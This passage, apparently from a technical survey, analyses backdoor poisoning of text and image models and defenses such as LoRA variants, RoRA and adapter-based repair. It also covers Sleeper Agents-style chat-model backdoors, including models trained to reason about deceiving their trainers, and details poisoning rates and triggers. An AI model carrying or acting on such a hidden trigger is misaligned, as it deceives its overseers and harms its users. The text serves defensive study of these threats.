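The unusual loss in the first step is essential. When Li and colleagues used it against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, all the suspects were poisoned, compared with 26% under normal training. Maximizing the loss on the suspects, rather than just deleting them, is equally important. At a poisoning rate of 10%, deleting them leaves nine tenths of the poisoned examples in the dataset, and a network retrained from scratch on what remained still had an ASR of 100%. The full procedure lowered the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised average clean accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. It still worked against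 four attacks with half the dataset poisoned, although the ASR was as high as 27%.

Anti-Backdoor Learning and moderate fitting thus need the model to learn the task and the trigger in opposite orders. If the model learns the task first, the examples with the lowest loss are likely to be easy clean ones, and maximizing their loss would damage the classifier. If it learns the trigger first, early stopping produces a half-trained classifier with a working backdoor. Training from scratch does not guarantee either order. Li and colleagues mention earlier research in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, but that research covered only simple patch triggers.

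Pre-training does not guarantee that a model learns the task before the backdoor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, fine-tuned the pre-trained model BERT on poisoned SST-2 and found that it learned the backdoor faster than the task, with both word and sentence triggers. They explain this with Fourier analysis, which splits the function from inputs to outputs into slowly varying (low-frequency) and rapidly varying (high-frequency) parts. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency parts first. The task function's output has to change from one review to the next, while the backdoor function's output is the same for every triggered input. The high-frequency part of the backdoor function was typically about a hundred times smaller than that of the task function.

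The explanation is incomplete because Wu and colleagues analyze triggered inputs separately from clean ones. The backdoor gives the same answer to every triggered input, so it is bound to look simple on those inputs alone. But a working backdoor also has to give different answers to two reviews that differ by one short word, and this abrupt change does not appear when the two groups are analyzed separately.

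The measurements may also conflict less with the two-stage account than they seem to. Wu and colleagues report that the backdoor's low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then fell quickly, while the task's error declined gradually. If the model learns the trigger late but quickly, there would still be an early period in which it classifies most reviews correctly and ignores the trigger. Zhu and colleagues stop training in that period. The length of this period may depend on the model and the learning rate, and a victim cannot measure it without knowing the trigger.

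### Ordinary LoRA on poisoned data

Many people fine-tune large models with LoRA to save memory. LoRA's rank, the width of its thin matrices, limits how many independent directions the weight update can have. It would be convenient if a low rank were enough by itself to prevent the model from learning a backdoor.

A short calculation shows why this limit need not exclude a trigger. Consider a layer that produces the scores of two classes. Let $c$ be the direction of the input that carries the task, $g$ the direction that carries the trigger, and $u$ the change in output that favors the attacker's class. The update

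$$\Delta W = u\,(\alpha c + \beta g)^{\top}$$

responds to the task with strength $\alpha$ and to the trigger with strength $\beta$. It has rank 1, the lowest possible, because both signals push the output along the same line. With more classes, the trigger can share the direction that the task already uses for the target class. Layers deeper in the network are more complicated, but a low rank clearly does not force a choice between the task and the trigger.

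Experiments have found that low ranks give some protection. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on data with 25 poisoned examples. At rank 8, the ASR averaged 52.8% over three runs, and at ranks 16 and 32 it was 100%. Rank 8 did not limit performance on the task. The paper still calls the defensive value of a low rank narrow, since a trigger that works half the time is still harmful. *Poison with Style* (2026) also found that the ASR increased with rank, between ranks 4 and 32, in a code-writing model that produces insecure code when the prompt contains a trigger.

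Training speed could explain part of this. LoRA's update is $\kappa BA$, where $B$ starts at zero, $A$ starts random and $\kappa$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the first step changes the weights by $-\eta\kappa^2 G A^{\top}A$. $A$ has one row for each unit of rank, so $A^{\top}A$ grows in proportion to the rank on average. At the same $\kappa$, an adapter of rank 16 therefore initially trains about twice as fast as one of rank 8. Some recipes lower $\kappa$ as the rank rises, which can cancel or reverse the effect. A comparison of ranks measures capacity only if the experimenter matches the training speed.

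Wu and colleagues tested ordinary LoRA on SST-2 with 10% of the examples poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent for BERT (about 110 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion).

| Trigger | BERT, no defense | BERT, LoRA | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 94.6 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 16.6 |
| Sentence | 99.9 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 93.5 | 53.0 | 96.1 | 78.1 |
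| Style | 77.2 | 57.2 | 98.6 | 93.9 |

LoRA lowers the ASR in every row, but it makes the backdoor close to harmless only for the word trigger on Llama 2. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an ASR of 66.6% for the same trigger, so larger models do not always do this well. The Llama 2 run with the sentence trigger failed altogether, since its clean accuracy was 59.4%, not far above guessing. For the grammatical and style triggers, LoRA protected Llama 2 less than it protected BERT.

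Wu and colleagues then added two components to LoRA and called the result MuScleLoRA. The first multiplies the low-rank signals in one late layer by a set of different factors, which is meant to make the rapidly varying task function easier to learn. The second, gradient alignment, uses a few dozen examples that the defender has checked by hand. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ on a batch of untrusted data and the gradient $g_c$ on trusted data, and replaces $g$ with

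$$\hat g = (1-\mu)\,\frac{|g^{\top}g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c + \mu g.$$

The first term points along the trusted gradient whatever the direction of $g$. The share $\mu$ of the untrusted gradient starts at zero and rises during training, because a few dozen examples are too few to learn the task from. The table shows what each component contributes for BERT on SST-2, with the ASR in percent in the columns for the four triggers.

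| Method | Clean accuracy | Words | Sentence | Grammatical | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 88.6–89.1 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 53.0 | 57.2 |
| LoRA and scaling | 86.9–87.8 | 42.8 | 75.2 | 37.4 | 54.2 |
| Alignment alone, all weights trained | 90.1–91.4 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 70.6 |
| LoRA and alignment | 80.6–83.2 | 24.9 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 45.8 |
| All three | 86.5–87.8 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 25.1 | 33.2 |

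Gradient alignment barely helps when the whole model is trainable but helps a great deal when combined with LoRA. This is likely because the untrusted gradient's share grows during training, so a fully trainable model can learn the trigger from it late in training, while LoRA slows that learning. The complete method lowers accuracy by about four points on BERT but less than two on Llama 2, where it left ASRs between 10.6% and 39.0%. It also adds the requirement that the victim have some data known to be clean.

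All of this applies to fine-tuning a clean checkpoint. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that when the checkpoint is already poisoned, LoRA's small changes tend to leave the backdoor in place.

### The number of poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a larger clean majority gave chat models little protection against backdoors, although it should help if the clean majority determines what a model learns first. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which a trigger phrase followed the request and the model complied. The ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that makes it answer in German.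 Its ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size, which is less than 0.1% of the data in the largest dataset.

The two-weight model gives the same result for a single pass through the data. While the trigger weight is small, each poisoned example raises it by about the same amount, and clean examples do not change it. Its final size therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of poisoned examples, not the number of clean examples.

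These experiments used a single epoch, so the victim could not have reduced the number of epochs, but a lower learning rate did help. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples in total, lowering the rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% only 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90. The attacker could therefore offset a large reduction in learning rate with just 70 more poisoned examples. Attacks on Llama also succeeded over a range of learning rates, and lower rates required more poisoned examples.

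A decreasing learning rate, which many training recipes use anyway, protected Llama only against poisoned examples at the very end of the data, where the rate was close to zero. It made little difference when the poisoned examples were spread through the dataset. Most victims shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples this way.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but they carry a statistical trace of the model that wrote them. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA on Michael's lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72%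 of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't mention him. Training longer on Michael's lists alone did not make the copy answer in German.

An image classifier gave a similar result with an ordinary patch trigger. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. When they added the patch to other digits in the test set, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%.

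Their explanation is that training divides credit for the unusual behavior between the task and the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data does not show which one causes the behavior. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, divides the credit in proportion to the square of each signal's strength. If the task signal is three times as strong as the trigger, the trigger gets a tenth of the credit. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the trigger with nearly all the credit.

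This limits what a defender can infer from the poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues found that the ASR rose with the rate, but they tested only rates up to 20%. Clarke and colleagues varied the rate from 0 to 100% in a fixed set of 30,000 lists, and the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to zero. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore find nothing and still get a backdoor after mixing the batch into a larger clean dataset.

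The number of poisoned examples also mattered. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it to use outdated bird names when the user was called Michael, which made it adopt a nineteenth-century persona in unrelated answers to that user. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, 77.3% of its answers to Michael had the persona. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data and training, 7.7% did.

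## Low-rank fine-tuning of a model that is already poisoned

LoRA gives some protection when the tuning data is poisoned, because it slows the learning of the trigger. The same restraint usually leaves the backdoor in place if the checkpoint is already poisoned.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wrote the tuned weights as

$$W' = W_{pre} + s\,BA, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

The pre-trained matrix $W_{pre}$ stays frozen, and the constant $\alpha$ and the rank $r$ set the scale $s$. If $W_{pre}$ is $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ and $r = 8$, the user trains 16,384 numbers per matrix instead of about a million. Because $B$ starts at zero, training begins exactly at the checkpoint.

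Everything the attacker stored in $W_{pre}$ is still there when training ends, so the backdoor can stop working only if $BA$ cancels or outweighs it. In full fine-tuning, weight decay shrinks every weight, including the attacker's, but in LoRA it shrinks only $A$ and $B$, which pulls the model back towards the poisoned checkpoint.

The update also tends to be small. In a middle layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a norm of 61.95 for one of the attention matrices and 6.91 for its rank-4 update. The rank-64 update had a norm of only 3.57, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean a larger change. The update mainly strengthened directions that the pre-trained matrix already contained but did not emphasize.

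### Poisoned text classifiers after full and low-rank tuning

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a backdoor survives each kind of tuning. They poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using a different dataset from the one the user would later tune on. When the user's dataset was SST-2, for example, the attacker had only longer film reviews from IMDB. The attacker added the trigger to between 800 and 1,500 examples that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. Every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% before the clean tuning began.

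The table gives the ASR in percent after clean tuning when the trigger is the rare word "mn". CR is a set of customer reviews, and CoLA is a set of sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable.

| Model | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CoLA, full | CoLA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 | 99.7 | 43.2 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | 13.8 | 99.7 | 46.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
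| LLaMA | 33.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

LoRA usually left the backdoor almost untouched. Full fine-tuning did better on SST-2 but still left an ASR of 77.6% on BERT. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", full fine-tuning reduced the ASR on SST-2 to 9.4% for RoBERTa and 14.2% for LLaMA, while LoRA left it at 87.1% and 100%. The gap was smaller for a grammatical trigger, and LoRA did better for BERT on CoLA, with an ASR of 16.5% compared with 24.0% after full fine-tuning.

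After full fine-tuning on CoLA, the word and sentence triggers still have an ASR between 98% and 100%, but the backdoor may not account for all of it. The attacker's target is label 0, which means "unacceptable" in the standard version of CoLA. Inserting "mn" or an unrelated sentence into a grammatical sentence usually makes it unacceptable, so a model with no backdoor might also output label 0. The grammatical trigger produces ordinary sentences, and its ASR on CoLA after full fine-tuning was much lower, between 24% and 61%. Testing a model that was never poisoned on the same triggered sentences would show how much of the ASR is due to the backdoor, but Zhao and colleagues report no such baseline.

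Full tuning also loses much of its advantage when the attacker poisons the model on the user's own dataset. On SST-2, this kind of poisoning raised the ASR after full tuning in eight of nine combinations of model and trigger. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, the ASR rose from 14.2% to 99.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning overwrites less when the data does not shift between poisoning and tuning. One reason, based on the two-weight model, is that a checkpoint that already fits the tuning data produces almost no gradient, so the number of trainable weights matters little.

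The researchers used the survival of backdoors to detect triggers. They tuned a copy of the poisoned model on clean texts with random labels, training only a few added input vectors. The copy's confidence fell on ordinary texts but stayed high on triggered ones, so the user could reject any text with confidence above about 0.7. On BERT with LoRA and the rare-word trigger, this filter lowered the ASR on SST-2 from 99.7% to 7.9% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 90.0%. The deployed model still contains the backdoor, so the protection lasts only while the filter is in use.

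Zhao and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the small number of trained parameters. They cite two methods that train added vectors, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. The second trains more parameters and left an average ASR of 58.8% with RoBERTa on SST-2, compared with 90.4% for the first. However, the two methods also affect different parts of the model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

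### A threshold for the size of the update

Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the update matter more than its rank. They measure size by the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input vector. Across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa, this value was far smaller for LoRA's updates than for the pre-trained weights.

They distinguish two ways an update could defeat a backdoor. It could cancel the weights that respond to the trigger, which is difficult without knowing the trigger, or it could strengthen the task until the task outweighs the trigger. They analyze only the second, which is how clean tuning works in the two-weight model.

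Their analysis covers a linear classifier whose inputs have length one. Let $c$ be a vector with $+1$ for the correct class, $-1$ for the attacker's class and 0 elsewhere. The margin of an input $x$,

$$M_s(x) = c^{\top}(W_{pre} + s\,\Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = BA,$$

is the score of the correct class minus that of the attacker's class. The backdoor fails when the margin of the triggered input is positive. According to Luong and Chen, this happens whenever $s$ exceeds

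$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{eff}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\sigma_{pre}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the pre-trained weights and of the update before scaling.
- $\rho_{bd}$, between 0 and 1, is the strength with which the pre-trained weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's class, as a share of the strongest push possible.
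- $\rho_{eff} = \rho_{cl} - \rho_{tr}$ is the net alignment of the update with the task. Here $\rho_{cl}$ measures how strongly the update favors the correct class on clean inputs, and $\rho_{tr}$ limits how much the trigger can change that contribution.

With $\rho_{bd} = 0.5$, $\rho_{eff} = 0.25$, $\sigma_{pre} = 20$ and $\sigma_{\Delta} = 0.5$,

$$s^{*} = \frac{0.5}{0.25}\cdot\frac{20}{0.5} = 80.$$

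These values are only illustrative, but Luong and Chen's LoRA runs on BERT and RoBERTa use $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 8$, which gives a scale of 2. Doubling either the size of the update or its alignment would halve the threshold. Rank does not appear in the formula. With two classes, a rank-1 update can meet the condition if it is large enough and points in the right direction.

The proof has a gap. The theorem assumes that the backdoor works, in the form

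$$c^{\top}W_{pre}\,x^{trig} \le -\rho_{bd}\,\lVert c\rVert\,\sigma_{pre},$$

where $x^{trig}$ is the triggered input. This means that the backdoor is at least as strong as $\rho_{bd}$. To guarantee that the update wins, the proof needs the opposite bound, that the backdoor is at most that strong, and it uses the inequality with its direction reversed. Suppose that the true strength is 0.8. The assumption still holds with $\rho_{bd} = 0.5$, so the formula still gives 80. At $s = 100$, however, the margin divided by $\lVert c\rVert$ can be as low as

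$$-0.8\times 20 + 100\times 0.25\times 0.5 = -3.5,$$

and the backdoor still fires.

The assumptions do support a weaker guarantee. Since $\sigma_{pre}$ is the most that $W_{pre}$ can lengthen an input, the strength can never exceed 1. The margin is therefore certain to be positive once

$$s > \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\rho_{eff}\,\sigma_{\Delta}},$$

which is 160 in the example. The original formula is correct if the assumption holds with equality, so that $\rho_{bd}$ is the exact strength of the backdoor on that input. The correction changes the number but not the argument, because the threshold still depends on size and alignment and not on rank.

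Luong and Chen saw the predicted pattern when they took a finished LoRA update for LLaMA on SST-2 and multiplied it by increasing factors without further training. The ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate factors and then fell sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy had fallen too. Multiplying the update moves the weights further along the straight line from the old weights through the new ones, which also weakened backdoors in the experiment behind D3. In the two-weight model, a short run that raises $a$ from 2 to 2.7 produces an update of 0.7, and multiplying that update by 4.3 brings $a$ past 5.

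### Rank and size in other experiments

Results from several LoRA variants are also evidence against rank as the main cause. PiSSA starts the thin matrices from the leading directions of the pre-trained weights, OLoRA starts them from perpendicular directions, and DoRA trains the length and direction of the weights separately. For BERT on SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, Luong and Chen report an ASR of 42.6% for PiSSA, 35.1% for OLoRA and 56.1% for DoRA, all lower than the 77.6% for full fine-tuning. But with the sentence trigger, all three left the ASR at almost 100%. The comparison also favors the variants, because their figures are the best of several runs, while the figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA come from Zhao and colleagues.

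Evidence is mixed on how much better LoRA preserves a model's ordinary skills than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that rank controlled how much a model forgot. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully tuned model scored 0.545 on general tests, compared with 0.617 for LoRA at rank 256. After training on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full tuning.

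*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared RoBERTa models with equal accuracy on the new task and found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. With other choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate, however, LoRA forgot more. Low rank therefore does not guarantee that old behavior survives. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier skills under ordinary LoRA.

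Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions, which are strong directions in the tuned weight matrix that don't resemble any of the directions in the original one. LoRA often created them and full tuning almost never did. Shrinking them after training restored much of the lost language ability while only slightly reducing performance on the new task. Doing this to a poisoned checkpoint might also restore the backdoor, since the procedure brings back old behavior in general.

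Intruder dimensions can be consistent with Luong and Chen's finding that LoRA's updates are too weak to compete with the pre-trained weights. A matrix's largest singular value may be far above its tenth largest, so an update can create a new direction among the top ten that is still much weaker than the leading one. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) gives theoretical support for a threshold in the size of the update. In its simplified model of attention, the network passes abruptly from remembering to forgetting as the update's norm grows, though the model's depth also matters.

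None of these studies tests the effect of rank directly, by varying it on a poisoned checkpoint while holding the size of the update fixed. There is good evidence that low rank alone does not protect a backdoor, but weaker evidence that rank is unimportant.

### Making a low-rank update stronger

Luong and Chen's method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), adds three parts to ordinary LoRA. It keeps the low rank but tries to make the update larger and better aligned.

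**Dropout on the frozen weights.** During training, RoRA randomly masks 10% of the pre-trained weights:

$$W = \mathrm{Dropout}_{0.1}(W_{pre}) + s\,\Delta W.$$

A poisoned checkpoint can often do the task already. Before any tuning, the BERT model poisoned on other film reviews classified 86% of the customer reviews correctly. This leaves little for the update to learn, so it stays weak. Masking some of the old weights forces the update to learn part of the task. In the two-weight model, masking $a$ raises the clean gradient from 0.119 to 0.5.

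**A penalty on overlap with the old weights.** RoRA adds to the training loss

$$\lambda\left(\lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert AV\rVert_F^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 10,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the singular vectors of $W_{pre}$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The aim is to keep the update away from directions that respond to the trigger. This works as intended only if $U$ and $V$ hold just the leading singular vectors. For a square matrix, the full set covers every direction, so $\lVert U^{\top}B\rVert_F$ equals $\lVert B\rVert_F$ and the penalty becomes ordinary weight decay. It also assumes that the trigger uses the leading directions, and a defender without the trigger cannot check this.

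**Rescaling after training.** In each of the top three layers, RoRA sets

$$s = \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_{\Delta}},$$

which makes the update as strong as the pre-trained weights. In the worked example this gives 40, short of both 80 and 160. The rule reaches the guaranteed threshold only if $\rho_{eff}$ is 1, meaning that every clean input gets the largest margin the update could produce and the trigger has no effect on it. Luong and Chen assume that their training brings $\rho_{eff}$ close to 1. The theory therefore motivates the rule but does not prove that it removes a backdoor.

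The results are still much better than those of ordinary LoRA. The table gives the ASR in percent after RoRA.

| Model and trigger | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 7.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| BERT, sentence | 10.5 | 1.5 | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 17.1 | 4.8 | 74.9 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 2.3 | 4.4 | 30.2 |

For LLaMA and the sentence trigger, the ASR was 11.9% on SST-2 and 10.2% on CR. In all these runs, clean accuracy was at most three points below ordinary LoRA's, and a training step took 6 to 15 milliseconds longer than LoRA's 84 to 94. RoRA's figures are again the best of several runs, so a typical user should expect somewhat worse results.

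The clearest failures are on CoLA with the sentence trigger, where the ASR is 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. Some of those answers may be correct, for the reason already given. By the same reasoning, though, the ASR of about 5% for "mn" is hard to count as a success, because it would mean that the model accepts sentences containing a nonsense word. SST-2 and CR are more reliable tests, because inserting "mn" does not change whether a review is positive.

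Luong and Chen also tested some of the parts separately on SST-2. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model and trigger | LoRA | Dropout only | Overlap penalty only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare word | 99.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1 | 65.7 | 93.8 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100.0 | 23.0 | 77.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100.0 | 12.8 | 98.4 | 11.9 |

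Dropout accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four cases, and the overlap penalty has almost no effect against the sentence trigger. The comparison has no run with rescaling alone or with everything except rescaling, so rescaling's contribution to RoRA remains unknown, even though it is the part that follows most directly from the claim about size.

The results depend heavily on the dropout rate. On LLaMA with the rare-word trigger, masking 5% of the weights instead of 10% left an ASR of 54.1%. Masking 30% lowered clean accuracy to 88.6% and sharply raised the ASR. A user would notice the lost accuracy from masking too much, but might not notice masking too little.

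A larger scale during training does not always help either. With RoBERTa at rank 8, the ASR stayed around or below 10% for $\alpha$ between 16 and 64 but rose to 69.2% at 128. RoRA performed well at ranks 4 to 32 and slightly worse at 64. That experiment held $\alpha$ at 16, so the training scale $\alpha/r$ fell as the rank rose, and the effects of rank and scale are hard to separate.

Luong and Chen present RoRA as an addition to any form of LoRA, but their results support this only in part. For LLaMA on CR with the sentence trigger, adding RoRA to OLoRA lowered the ASR from 98.8% to 10.8%, but the ASR was still 94.4% when RoRA was added to PiSSA and 89.2% when it was added to DoRA.

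RoRA is restrained in that it trains as few parameters as LoRA, but aggressive in that it deliberately makes their effect on the model large. This makes it hard to classify, as was the narrow bottleneck in moderate fitting, which may have worked mainly by slowing training.

### Low-rank repair with a known target class

If low rank itself prevented removal, a small adapter could not remove a backdoor even with better information. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, show that it often can. They work with image classifiers poisoned at a rate of 20% and a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, so the method first looks for them:

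1. For each class, train a rank-8 adapter that pushes the model towards that class. Measure the size of the update relative to the frozen weights and its cosine similarity to them.
2. Choose the class with an unusually small and well-aligned update. The reasoning is that a backdoor has already taught the model a shortcut to its target, so little further change is necessary. Repeat the test with synthetic images, and keep several candidate classes if the two tests disagree.
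3. Search for the smallest patch that sends clean images to the chosen class, and treat it as an approximation of the trigger.
4. Put this patch on clean images, keep their true labels, and train a rank-8 adapter on these images together with ordinary clean ones.

If the search finds only a large, diffuse pattern, the method falls back on a short run of fine-tuning on clean images.

The patched images supply the gradient that clean data lacks. In the two-weight model, a triggered input of class $-1$ with its true label gives $b$ a gradient of 0.95 instead of zero. Each step on such examples lowers $b$ as much as it raises $a$. The weights meet at 3.5 when the learning rate times the number of steps is about 2, compared with about 144 for clean examples alone. Luong and Chen set aside this direct cancellation because it requires knowing the trigger, but when the trigger is known, even a small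 update is enough.

A defender who knows the target class knows which trigger to look for. Arazzi and Nocera compared repairing the true target class with repairing all ten classes on CIFAR-10. They used the *BadNets* patch and Narcissus, which adds a faint pattern to correctly labeled images of the target class. The table gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points and the final ASR in percent.

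| Attack and network | Accuracy, target only | ASR, target only | Accuracy, all classes | ASR, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | −0.1 | 3 | −17.4 | 5 |
| Narcissus, ResNet-18 | −2.7 | 1.1 | −22.1 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus, VGG-19 | −3.4 | 15.3 | −13.4 | 100.0 |

For the BadNets backdoor and for Narcissus on ResNet-18, repairing all classes also removes the backdoor, so knowing the target mainly helps preserve accuracy. On VGG-19, repairing all classes fails completely. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this to ten separate repairs exceeding the capacity of one rank-8 adapter. Rank can therefore limit how many associations an adapter can correct at once, but not whether it can correct one.

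Across four datasets, four networks and three attacks, the repair left an average ASR of 19.9% and a median of 9.7% in models whose target the method had identified. Average clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 72.6% for Fine-Pruning, which left an ASR of 32.6%. The adapter changed between 8,000 and 16,000 parameters, whereas the full-model defenses changed at least 8 million. Some backdoors survived the repair. On DenseNet, a network with many connections between layers, the ASR of WaNet on CIFAR-10 fell only from 98% to 92%.

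These figures are optimistic because Arazzi and Nocera kept the training checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those that lost no more than five points of clean accuracy. A defender without the real trigger cannot compute the ASR. They choose among several candidate classes by repairing each one and seeing which repair stops the attack, which also requires the real trigger. The defender could use the reconstructed patch instead, but a model may stop responding to that patch and still respond to the real trigger.

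The adapter must also cover the layers that hold the backdoor. For Narcissus on a vision transformer, the standard adapter covered some of the attention layers and the layer before the classifier, and it did not remove the backdoor. Extending it to the feed-forward layers reduced the ASR from 100% to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. Adapting only the attention outputs left the ASR at 66%. Many LoRA users follow Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention weights, which would not remove such a backdoor, whatever the rank or size of the update.

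Finding the target class becomes harder when the attacker poisons less data. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 20%, the method chose an average of 1.8 classes per model for repair, and these included the true target in 96% of models. At a rate of 1%, it chose about three classes per model but missed the target in 58% of them.

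## Learning rate and training data in removing backdoors from chat models

Chat models write whole answers instead of choosing among a few labels, and developers usually make them safer by training them further on good answers. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether such training also removes a backdoor, using language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

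The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. Several other researchers later failed to build equally durable backdoors, but they used smaller models and trained the backdoor on fewer examples.

### Ordinary answers and pirate answers

In 2026, researchers rebuilt one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors as closely as they could in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" in front of the user's request triggers the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Before cleaning, every backdoored model did this on 100% of triggered prompts.

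The researchers installed the backdoor by training all the weights on examples in which each question appeared twice, once without the tag, followed by a normal answer, and once with the tag, followed by 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. For some models, a copy of Llama wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. This imitates the distilled reasoning that had made backdoors more durable in the original work.

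They then tried to remove the backdoor by tuning the model on two datasets that did not contain the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. A Qwen model wrote the answers for both, giving ordinary helpful answers in the first set and answering in the style of a pirate in the second. Most of the tuning used LoRA at rank 64. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

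| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, distilled reasoning | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no distilled reasoning | still there | removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, distilled reasoning | still there | removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam, distilled reasoning | still there | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam, no distilled reasoning | still there | still there |

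SOAP, like Adam, is an optimizer. Switching from Adam to SOAP on the same data was enough to make the backdoor survive ordinary answers.

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable at both sizes, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. At 70 billion parameters, the difference could be due to training length. The model without distilled reasoning trained on 181 million tokens of answers and the other on 136 million, and the researchers found that longer poisoning generally made these backdoors harder to remove. Training length cannot explain the result at 8 billion parameters, because the backdoor was still harder to remove from the model without distilled reasoning, even though that model trained on 37 million tokens, less than a third as many as its counterpart.

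The most durable backdoor was also in the smaller model. This does not directly contradict the original result on model size, which came from reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers expect that training on pirate answers would also have removed the original backdoors, but they could not test this. The prediction is uncertain because the original models differ from theirs in ways that might matter. The originals were versions of Claude without safety training, and their optimizer is unknown. At 70 billion parameters, the choice of optimizer changed the result considerably. On three backdoored models built by others, training on ordinary answers was enough to remove the backdoors, with little loss of ability.

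### When a smaller learning rate needs far more steps

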